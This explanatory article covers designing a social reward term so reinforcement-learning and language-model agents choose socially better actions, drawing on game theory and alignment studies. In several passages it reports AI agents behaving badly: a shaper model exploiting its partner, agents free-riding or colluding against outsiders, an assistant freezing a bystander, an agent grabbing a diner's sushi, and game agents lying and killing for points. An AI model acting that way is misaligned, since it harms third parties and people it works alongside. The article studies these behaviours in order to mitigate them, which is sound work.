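# Adding a Reward That Makes an Agent Choose the Socially Better Action

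## The individually optimal action and the socially best action

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and that an observer can usefully describe as pursuing a goal. Korinek and Balwit (2022) use this definition in *Aligned with Whom?* because it covers people, companies, governments and AI systems, though they admit it is shallow. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. A designer chooses the reward, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects the most reward.

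An agent's actions may affect several parties while its reward reflects the concerns of only one. The agent then takes the action that earns the highest reward, even if another action would give the other parties a much better chance of getting what they need. One remedy is to add a second term to the reward so that the action that serves the other parties earns the most.

### Expected utility and reward

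An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to. Expected utility theory deals with this by scoring each action with a weighted average. Take every outcome o that the action a might have, multiply its value (its utility, U) by its probability given the action, and add up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Under the theory, an agent should take the action with the highest score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would rank the same,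 but leaving the umbrella would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it would score 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Adding the same constant to every utility never changes the choice.

None of this requires selfishness. Someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, and the theory accommodates that without strain.

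In reinforcement learning, reward plays the role of utility. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the "maximum expected utility principle" to describe the agent's task as choosing a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The agent's own reward is whatever reward it has before anyone adds to it. The individually optimal action is the one with the highest expected own reward.

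### One agent and three actions

Suppose a warehouse robot has shelves to stock, while a second robot nearby has fallen behind with an urgent order that must leave on the next truck. The first robot is rewarded only for stocking its shelves, but the customers waiting for the order want it to make the truck. Getting the order onto the truck is a social goal, meaning an outcome that matters to people or agents other than the one choosing. An action's goal probability is the probability that the social goal is achieved if the agent takes that action. The numbers below are invented.

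| Action | Own reward | Goal probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: finish own task | 10 | 0.40 |
| B: help a little | 8 | 0.70 |
| C: help fully | 5 | 0.90 |

The robot compares 10, 8 and 5 and takes A. Its calculation doesn't use the last column, so this isn't a mistake. The designer, thinking of the customers, wants C, which cuts the chance of a missed truck from 60% to 10%. C is the socially best action, meaning the available action with the highest goal probability.

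Write r(a) for the expected own reward of an action and p(a) for its goal probability. The design problem is to find an added term S, the social reward, such that

argmax (r(a) + S(a)) = argmax p(a)

where "argmax" stands for the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The right-hand side is C, so the left-hand side has to come out as C too. An S that is the same for every action can't do this. Give the robot 100 extra points whatever it does, and the totals are 110, 108 and 105, with A still on top. And since reward points and probabilities come in different units, a designer will usually multiply S by some number, the weight, on which it depends whether C wins.

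Decision theorists have long disagreed about how to read the phrase "if the agent takes that action." Evidential decision theorists read P(o | a) as an ordinary conditional probability, so an outcome counts toward an action's value even if the action is only evidence for it. Causal decision theorists count only what the action would cause. The two readings agree when the action is statistically independent of the background state of the world and both readings assign the same probabilities to the action's possible outcomes in each state. For goal probability, a designer wants the causal reading. If robots mostly offered help with orders that would reach the truck on time anyway, helping would be good evidence of success but would do little to cause it.

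### Many steps and many agents

Most agents make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and the standard model for this is a Markov decision process. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines one by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that sets how much less a later reward counts. (With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.) "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For any state and action, the Q-value is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with the best possible policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. The values 10, 8 and 5 in the warehouse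 table can be read as the Q-values of three actions in a single state.

In the table, the warehouse robot gives something up by helping and gets nothing in return. In a social dilemma, agents who refuse to cooperate also hurt themselves. Each does best individually by not cooperating, whatever the others do or at least given what they are likely to do, yet all of them end up worse off than if all had cooperated. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the usual story of two suspects tempted to confess, and also one in which Bill and Rose each own a cap but prefer the colour of the other's. Say each values the cap they start with at 1 and the other's at 2. Cooperating means giving one's cap away, and defecting means keeping it. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

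| | Rose gives her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives his cap | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps his cap | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Bill does better by keeping either way, so keeping "strictly dominates" giving. The same holds for Rose, so both keep and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had given. Any game has this structure if the payoffs, from highest to lowest, are for defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

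Researchers train agents on versions that unfold over many steps. In the game Clean Up, for instance, apples keep growing only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no direct reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that agents fail to cooperate in games of this kind when each learns only from its own reward.

When Bill and Rose both keep their caps, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. Bill would drop from 1 to 0 by giving his cap while Rose kept hers, and the same is true for Rose. No other combination is an equilibrium. If both give, either could move from 2 to 3 by keeping instead, and if only one gives, that agent could move from 0 to 1 by keeping. Equilibrium is a weaker condition than dominance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a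 game with three moves in which defection no longer dominates but mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be good for anyone. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in a row. They seem to have been interested in the game because they thought it refuted the idea that equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games. John Nash answered that a hundred rounds make a different game from one round, so the players' failure to defect throughout was no evidence about what is rational in a single play. The bad outcome of a single play therefore remains a problem. A designer who wants Bill and Rose to swap has to change the payoffs, and when several agents choose at once, the effect of any change depends on what the others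 do.

### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

An AI system's own reward usually comes from whoever builds or runs it, whom Korinek and Balwit call the operator. In their terms, a system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with the operator's, whatever it does to third parties, and social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them.

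The main example has two versions. In the first, Mark builds a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network, discovers that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system has done what its operator wanted, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. In the second, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The system then fails on direct alignment too, even if its code is identical, because the goal Mark gave it was narrower than his own goals.

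There is no reason to expect that enough progress on direct alignment would eventually produce social alignment. Korinek and Balwit break direct alignment into working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. None of these steps involves anyone else's interests. If all three are done perfectly for a warehouse owner who only wants shelves stocked, the robot takes A every time.

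The exception is an operator who already gives everyone else's welfare full weight. Korinek and Balwit grant that such a perfect altruist would close the gap, but add that an altruist who misreads society's preferences, or fails to notice when they change, becomes a dictator. This seems right, and it applies equally to a well-meaning designer who adds a social reward.

Social alignment also doesn't require eliminating externalities. A company whose AI system wins customers from a rival harms the rival, and most societies accept that kind of harm. Korinek and Balwit ask for the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose. By that standard, C isn't automatically the right action for the robot. The label "socially best" is based on one probability and leaves out the five points of shelf-stocking that C gives up, which somebody presumably wanted. A society that weighed both might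 choose B. The design problem assumes the designer has already decided that the goal is worth the lost shelf-stocking.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, make a similar distinction between "Task Reliability", where a system does what we want it to do, and "Social Judiciousness", where its outputs don't create or worsen undesirable social trends. They add that Social Judiciousness concerns a system in the setting where people deploy it, not just the model. If so, adding a term to the reward function can address only part of the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even agents that are each aligned can form a misaligned group, though it concedes that none of the studies it relies on established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

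### What different fields call the added term

Several fields study this problem, and they use different names for the same device. The oldest version comes from economics, where taxes and subsidies are the classic fix for externalities. They change the payoffs of people whose goals are already fixed. An AI designer can write the goals directly, but Korinek and Balwit regard the two approaches as fundamentally equivalent, since people use incentives when they can't reprogram the agent. In evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, the device is called an institutional reward. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), an institution spends θ on each cooperator, which raises the cooperator's payoff by aθ, where a measures the scheme's efficiency.

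In machine ethics, the added term often resembles social approval. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) includes agents that learn to maximise praise and minimise blame from other agents, who praise sharing food and blame keeping it. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) uses a "normative utility" that rises with compliance with a set of rules and falls with the expected cost of sanctions. The agent adds this utility to a score for personal values, subtracts terms for suspected deception and for fairness, and takes the action with the highest total.

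Institutional rewards, approval and normative utility all reward a kind of conduct. Multi-agent reinforcement learning more often rewards an agent for how other agents fare. The added term is then a social preference, an idea from behavioural economics and social psychology, and Mohamed and colleagues call the sum of own reward and social term a social utility. Others call the term an intrinsic reward, to distinguish it from the environment's reward; *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) builds one from the rewards of an agent's preferred neighbours in a network. In AI safety, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add an "auxiliary reward" based on the future returns that others can expect, and multiply it and the agent's own reward by separate "caring coefficients". The agent is the original, oblivious one when the coefficient on others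 is 0 and its own is 1, and it ignores its own reward when its own coefficient is 0.

Research on collective intelligence, which is about how to reward many agents so that the whole group does well, replaces the agent's reward instead of adding to it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares two rewards in a simulation of 168 agents. The first gives every agent the group's result. The second, called "WL", subtracts from that result a term computed with the agent's own contribution held fixed. The subtraction removes most of the noise from the other agents' behaviour and leaves the effect of the one agent. Later researchers call this a difference reward.

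## Deciding whether a social reward is needed

A social reward takes work to build and can go wrong. The designer has to estimate the goal probability of each action, choose a weight, and make sure the agent can't collect the extra points in unintended ways. It makes sense to check first that the agent needs the extra term and that nothing simpler would work.

### Comparing the two best actions

If the socially best action is already optimal for the agent individually, the agent will take it without a social reward, and adding one can only introduce mistakes.

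The two actions may also tie. Suppose the warehouse robot's shelves could wait until tomorrow, so that it earned 10 points whether it finished its own task, helped a little or helped fully. A bonus of 0.01 for helping fully would then make that the robot's best action. An agent that learns its Q-values from experience gets them slightly wrong, so its bonus should be larger than the typical error. With the original numbers, helping fully earns 5 points less than the robot's best action, and the right remedy depends on the reason for the gap.

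### Why the two actions differ

Sometimes an action harms someone other than the agent taking it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) simulates a road on which several cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. Each car loses 1 point for every time step it spends on the road, and the ambulance loses 100. A car that lets the ambulance through one step sooner saves it 100 points, but the car's own reward doesn't include those points, so the car drives on.

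Free-riding is a little different because the agent does get part of the benefit. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven language-model agents each received 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members split it equally. If all seven share one pool, a token in it is worth 1.6 to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it, so each agent does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) applies the general condition, described by the economist Bengt Holmström, to AI agents. Effort is socially worthwhile if it adds more to the team's output than it costs, but the agent benefits from making the effort only if its own share of that addition exceeds the cost.

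A short horizon can produce the same behaviour without any conflict of interest. For example, the warehouse robot might lose 5 points by helping now and receive help worth 10 points twenty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later help counts as only 1.2 points, so the robot doesn't help. The designer can fix this by raising the discount factor to 0.99, which makes the later help count as 8.2 points. Often, though, short-sighted behaviour also harms others. In the game Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so an agent that strips a patch leaves fewer apples for itself and everyone else later. A longer horizon makes the agent account for only its own loss.

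Finally, the agent may lack information about what its action does. If the robot already loses points whenever an order misses the truck, and it still doesn't help, perhaps it can't detect that the other robot has fallen behind. In that case it needs information. A designer can test this by giving it the missing fact and seeing whether its choice changes. If the agent's reward ignores the truck altogether, the information won't change its choice.

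### Cheaper remedies

When a few recognisable actions cause the problem, the designer can "mask" them so that the agent can't select them. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) used masks to enforce promises: if two players offered each other identical contracts, the environment made them take the promised actions. When two agents with this ability played against a third without it, they eliminated the third and drew with each other. Enforced cooperation therefore doesn't always benefit everyone.

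A ban requires someone to specify in advance which actions are wrong in which situations. A rule like "Help when the order is late and your own shelves can wait" is much harder to write down than "Never block the fire exit." Christoffersen and colleagues point out that in the river-cleaning game Clean Up, the designer would have to write the whole cleaning policy by hand. Players can also give up actions voluntarily, which game theorists call disarmament. According to Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), disarmament improves outcomes but can't resolve every social dilemma.

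Repeated play leaves all the actions available, but bad ones lower an agent's later payoffs. Suppose Bill and Rose have a 0.8 chance of playing again after each round, which gives them five rounds on average. If Rose responds to one refusal by keeping her cap in every later round, Bill can expect 2 × 5 = 10 from giving every time. Keeping earns him 3 at once and then 1 in each of the four further rounds he can expect, or 7 in all. Giving therefore earns him more, as it does whenever the chance of another round is above 0.5.

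Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if the players see what their partners did and don't know which round is the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Willis and colleagues add that shirking can be hard to detect, and that repetition creates good equilibria without removing the bad ones.

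A binding contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose Bill and Rose agree that anyone who keeps a cap while the other gives will pay the other 1.5. If Rose gives, Bill now gets 2 by giving and 1.5 by keeping. If she keeps, he gets 1.5 by giving and 1 by keeping. Giving has become the dominant action, and both are glad to sign because the alternative is 1 each. (The worked example in Christoffersen and colleagues is this game with 3 subtracted from every payoff.)

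The paper also proves that if everyone can see the state of the game and the agents have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one that holds from every state onwards, so it can't depend on empty threats. The contract must be able to identify whoever deviates, and the proof allows only one agent to propose contracts. With two or more proposers, equilibria with a lower total payoff can return. The single proposer also keeps the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused.

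*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these remedies on four social dilemmas, with six language models in every possible match-up. Each model was told to maximise its own points. In the table below, 0% means everybody defects and 100% means everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score more points become more common.

| Remedy | Requirement | Share of cooperative gain | After selection |
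|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | Visible history, unknown end | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation with changing partners | Records of partners' past play | 23–32% | not computed |
| Mediator that plays for those who delegate | Trusted third party with a public plan | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Enforceable payments | 80% | 100% |

In theory each remedy can sustain full cooperation, so the differences in the third column come from the models. Reputation did worst, and surprisingly it did worse when models had more information about their partners' past partners. Everybody defecting also remains an equilibrium under every remedy.

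A more basic limit is that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts all work by making cooperation benefit the players, and the customers waiting for the warehouse order aren't players. They can't return the robot's favour or sign a contract with it, and two robots that cooperate perfectly with each other may still ignore them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can amount to collusion against everyone else.

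A designer can also leave a trained agent's reward alone and adjust its choices while it runs. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, using agents that had learned to score points in text-based games where lying, stealing and killing often raise the score. They trained classifiers to predict whether an action involves a given kind of harm, and mixed the classifiers' preferences with the agent's own action probabilities. An even mix cut ethical violations from 162 to 100, on a scale where random play is 100. But it also cut the game score from 29.7 to 15.6, so the agent lost most of its advantage over random play, which scores 12.0. An agent whose training had included a penalty for harmful actions still scored 27.7, with 106 violations.

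Steering avoids retraining, which may matter more than points in some settings. But it requires labelled examples of the harm in question, and the classifiers were only 88.8% accurate on average. Steering can also increase harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the steering direction on the agent trained with the penalty, deception and killing rose nearly to the original agent's level.

### Conflict and coordination

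The social optimum is the combination of actions with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it isn't an equilibrium, so Bill and Rose won't keep giving unless the payoffs or the rules change. In the Stag Hunt, the social optimum is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching it.

In this game, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for mushrooms, which is safe. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tests simple learners on a version where a successful hunt is worth 2 and foraging is worth 1. The paper varies the payoff for hunting alone; here it is −1.

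| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Forage | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Whether both players are hunting the stag or both are foraging for mushrooms, neither gains by switching alone. A player who thinks the partner will hunt with probability p expects 2p − (1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so hunting is better only if p is above 2/3. If two learners both start with p below 2/3, they will forage, see each other forage, and lower their estimates of p further.

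Peysakhovich and Lerer made learners "prosocial" by giving them a weighted average of their own reward and their partner's. With equal weights, each player gets (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 when only one hunts. Hunting is now worth 2p and foraging 1 − p, so the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Both equilibria remain, but learners reach the better one from many more starting points. In the simulations, making one member of a pair prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

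Coordination was harder in larger groups. With five players in a star-shaped network, a prosocial player at the centre made it much more likely that everyone would hunt, but a single prosocial player had little influence in a network where everybody played everybody. Results were worst in a "weak-link" game, where the payoff depends on whoever makes the least effort, and even five prosocial players coordinated poorly.

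Language models can get stuck in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of a very small model, gemma-2-2b-it, on a repeated Stag Hunt in which the safe option is to hunt hare. In nine of ten baseline runs both agents settled on hare, and the average reward was 1.30 per step. They then replaced one agent with a "shaper", which updates only after its partner has been through several rounds of learning, and so learns how its own moves affect the partner's later behaviour. With the same payoffs, every run now ended with both agents hunting stag, for about 3.96 each. Larger models may also get stuck. Tewolde and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium in a Stag Hunt.

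The distinction matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the shaper used its influence to exploit its partner, earning 3.96 to the partner's 0.10. Two ordinary learners earned 1 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained mutual cooperation only after changing the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. When they instead gave the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. Peysakhovich and Lerer had warned that a lone prosocial agent can be exploited in a true dilemma.

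In a coordination problem, the designer may need an added reward only during training, or may need only potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. In a conflict, the designer has to keep the incentive in place.

### Measuring what the agent already does

The diagnosis so far assumes an agent that maximises a known reward. Language models also have tendencies from their training, so a payoff table may not predict what they do.

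The published results seem to contradict each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which three models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma at least as much as a typical human, but Tewolde and colleagues found that modern models almost always defect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a 15-round common-pool experiment in which agents could join a group that could reward and punish its members. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and counted as a free rider 69% of the time.

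The instructions probably explain much of this difference. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal. But the experiments also used different models and games, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

Models can also seem to cooperate because of the stakes when they would cooperate anyway. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where members of a group that contributes too little risk losing what they have left. Most models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero. Anyone who had tested them only at high risk would have concluded that they were responding to it.

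Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, tested six models in a simulated city with 225 agents and nine housing blocks that hold 50 agents each. An agent's utility peaks at 1 in a half-full block. It is 0.9 in a block that is 60% full and 0.8 in one that is 40% full, so agents have an incentive to leave emptier blocks for fuller ones, even though the city does best with 25 agents in each. The prompt asked agents to consider both their own utility and everyone's. The researchers counted a move as altruistic if it helped the city without benefiting the mover, and as egoistic if it hurt the city without hurting the mover. "Welfare" is the city's final total utility divided by the highest possible total.

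| Model | Welfare | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves | Welfare with message board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.934 |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.944 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.000 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.000 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 1.000 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1.000 | 53.8% | 0.0% | 1.000 |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists" and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers". The two groups clearly differ in welfare, but the labels oversimplify the models' behavior. Without the message board, Qwen2.5-7B made no egoistic moves, and a third of its moves hurt both itself and the city, which looks more like confusion than selfishness. o3-mini hardly adapted. The board helped o1-mini a good deal without any change to its reward, as agents posted and endorsed appeals to stay put and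 keep the blocks balanced. A designer might therefore try communication before a social reward for o1-mini, while Gemini-2.5-pro needed no further improvement.

Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight and four frontier models in a game where helping another agent lowers an agent's own reward. Each of two agents must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can check which one. Checking lowers the agent's reward by 0.10 and means giving up a local task worth 0.35. An agent that checks can post a warning, and a team reward of 0.50 arrives only if both agents choose correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol checked every time, and its teams always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 90.0% of the time with 77.8% success, Muse Spark 1.1 checked 51.1% of the time with 22.2% success, and Fable 5 checked 26.7% of the time and never succeeded. The best open-weight model reached 27.3%,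 and random choice reached 11.7%.

A second experiment suggests that Fable 5 is not selfish. Malenfant scripted the partner so that paying for the information always led to team success, and varied the cost k and the share s of the team's reward that went to the model. Paying then earns the model s and costs it 0.35 + k, so it's worthwhile for the model only if s > 0.35 + k. When s is smaller, paying still benefits the pair.

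Over 3,015 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own reward closely. It never paid when doing so would leave it 0.05 worse off, paid 68.9% of the time at an exact tie, and always paid when it stood to gain 0.05. For an agent like this, comparing its own rewards predicts its behaviour well, and a small bonus is enough to settle a tie. But Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying was against its own interest, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. All three models correctly identified which action gave them the higher reward, so these weren't arithmetic errors.

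Fable 5 appears to need no social reward if a designer runs only the scripted test, but to need one badly if they run only the full game. In the full game, its answers followed the required format only about half the time, which was part of its trouble, and a reward for helping is the wrong way to fix that. The test has to match the setting where the agent will work, and it should record each step towards the goal as well as the final result.

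### When to add a social reward

A designer has good reason to add a lasting social reward when all of these conditions hold:

- In tests with its real instructions, tools and partners, the agent often fails to take the socially best action.
- It still fails when it knows how its actions affect others and can carry out the helpful action correctly.
- The benefit of helping doesn't come back to the agent within any horizon the designer could reasonably give it.
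- Nobody can specify in advance which actions to forbid, or nobody can enforce the ban.
- Those who would benefit can't reciprocate, make an enforceable contract with the agent or share a mediator with it, or such arrangements have already failed in tests.
- Steering the agent while it runs would sacrifice too much of its own task, or there isn't enough labelled data to do it.
- Where several agents choose at once, the social optimum isn't already an equilibrium. If it is, an added reward during training may be enough.

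## Defining the social goal and estimating its probability

In the warehouse example, the designer knew what the customers wanted and how likely each action was to achieve it. Real designers rarely start with either. They have to decide whose goals count, whether to aim for one event or allow for many possible goals, and how to combine the goals of people who want different things. Then they have to predict what each action will do.

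### Goal probability and social welfare

The action most likely to achieve a goal can be a bad choice, because the probability of achieving the goal doesn't account for the action's other effects. Suppose a goal is worth 100 to the people who want it. Action X achieves it with probability 0.90 but causes other people a loss of 50, while action Y achieves it with probability 0.85 and harms nobody.

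| Action | Goal probability | Expected benefit | Cost to others | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Y | 0.85 | 85 | 0 | 85 |

An agent that maximises goal probability takes X, although Y leaves society better off by 45. In general, if the goal is worth V and the action costs others c(a), expected welfare is p(a) · V − c(a). X's extra 0.05 of probability makes up for its cost only if V is above 1,000. (The agent's own losses don't belong in c(a), because its own reward already counts them.)

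If every available action has equally bad side effects for others, c(a) doesn't affect the ranking, and goal probability is the right target. It's also a good target when the goal matters so much that a small gain in probability outweighs any difference in side effects, as when one action is more likely to save a life and the other only saves some time. Sometimes the designer can write the side effects into the goal. If the goal is "the order reaches the truck in time and nobody gets hurt", a robot that injures someone on the way has failed. This works for a few harms that the designer can list in advance. When the side effects are varied or come in degrees, the designer should reward welfare itself.

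### Whose goals count

A helpful agent can harm people whom the designer left out of the social goal. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps a user while a bystander pursues their own goals on the same five-by-five grid. The assistant can move boxes that block the way.

The researchers trained one assistant to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, and another to increase the user's empowerment. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect the state they end up in a few steps later, and it is zero if every action leads to the same state. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than under an assistant that acts at random.

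| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. An assistant could also harm the bystander by neglecting them. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed that corner.

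To fix this, Yang and colleagues added the bystander to the assistant's objective, weighted equally with the user. They tested it in 106 layouts where the empowerment-trained assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also traces egoistic and altruistic behaviour to whose empowerment an agent maximises.

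The weight given to each person matters as much as who is included. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give an example with three agents who walk to an exit and lose 1 point per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. Agent 1 chooses first and gives agent 3 the same weight as itself. If it gives agent 2 a weight of 0, it cuts through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it loses 50 points to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the long way.

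### Average, worst case and harm avoidance

Even after deciding whose interests to consider, a designer may not know what those people want. *Be Considerate* represents this uncertainty with a set of value functions and a probability P(V) for each function V. A value function gives the total future reward that someone can expect from each state. The functions can stand for different people or for different guesses about what one person wants.

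When the acting agent finishes its task in state s′, its reward for that last step is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where r₁ is its own reward, γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. On earlier steps it gets only α₁ · r₁. The paper offers three main choices for F:

- The average: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- The worst case: F(s′) = the smallest V(s′) among all value functions with non-zero probability
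- Harm avoidance: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state

The harm-avoidance formula caps each value at its starting level, so the agent loses reward if it worsens others' prospects but gains none by improving them.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with. The agents enter a grid at different places and lose 1 point per step. The first agent plays with the doll and then chooses where to leave it. The numbers below are for an invented version with three later players, all equally likely, where each player's value is minus the number of steps to the doll.

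| Where the doll ends up | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Average | Worst case | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it started | −6 | −6 | −2 | −4.67 | −6 | **−4.67** |
| Near Ann and Ben | −1 | −1 | −9 | **−3.67** | −9 | −7 |
| Between all three | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | **−4** | −5.33 |

The average favours putting the doll near Ann and Ben, since most players are there. The worst case favours a spot in between. Harm avoidance favours not moving the doll, because any move takes it further from Cleo. The paper's example has more agents but gives similar results. The average puts the doll close to most of them, the worst case puts it as close as possible to the furthest one, and harm avoidance keeps it where it is because moving it would hurt agent 6.

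When the value functions are guesses, the worst-case formula doesn't account for how probable each guess is, so one very pessimistic guess with a probability of 0.001 can determine the agent's choice. All three formulas can also give the agent a reason never to finish, because if the others' prospects are negative, it avoids the penalty by carrying on forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen with the average formula if there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and it's always possible to finish.

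### Future tasks and interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, assume even less about what people want. Somebody may later ask the agent to do something else in the same environment, so they reward it for remaining able to. Each possible future task i is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. If the agent would need Nᵢ(s) steps to get there from state s, the task is worth γ raised to the power Nᵢ(s). The added reward is

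r(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where β is the weight, F(i) is the probability of task i, E is the expected value, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. An agent that breaks a vase loses the value of every future task that needs the vase intact.

The agent also loses future tasks when someone else uses something up. If a person is about to eat a plate of sushi, every task that involves the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent can earn more reward by taking the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They tested for it with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a diner, and the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode.

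A baseline policy, which is a default course of action such as doing nothing, removes the incentive. The designer imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline from the start and is now in state s′. A future task gives a reward only once both agents have reached the target, so its value is γ raised to the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′).

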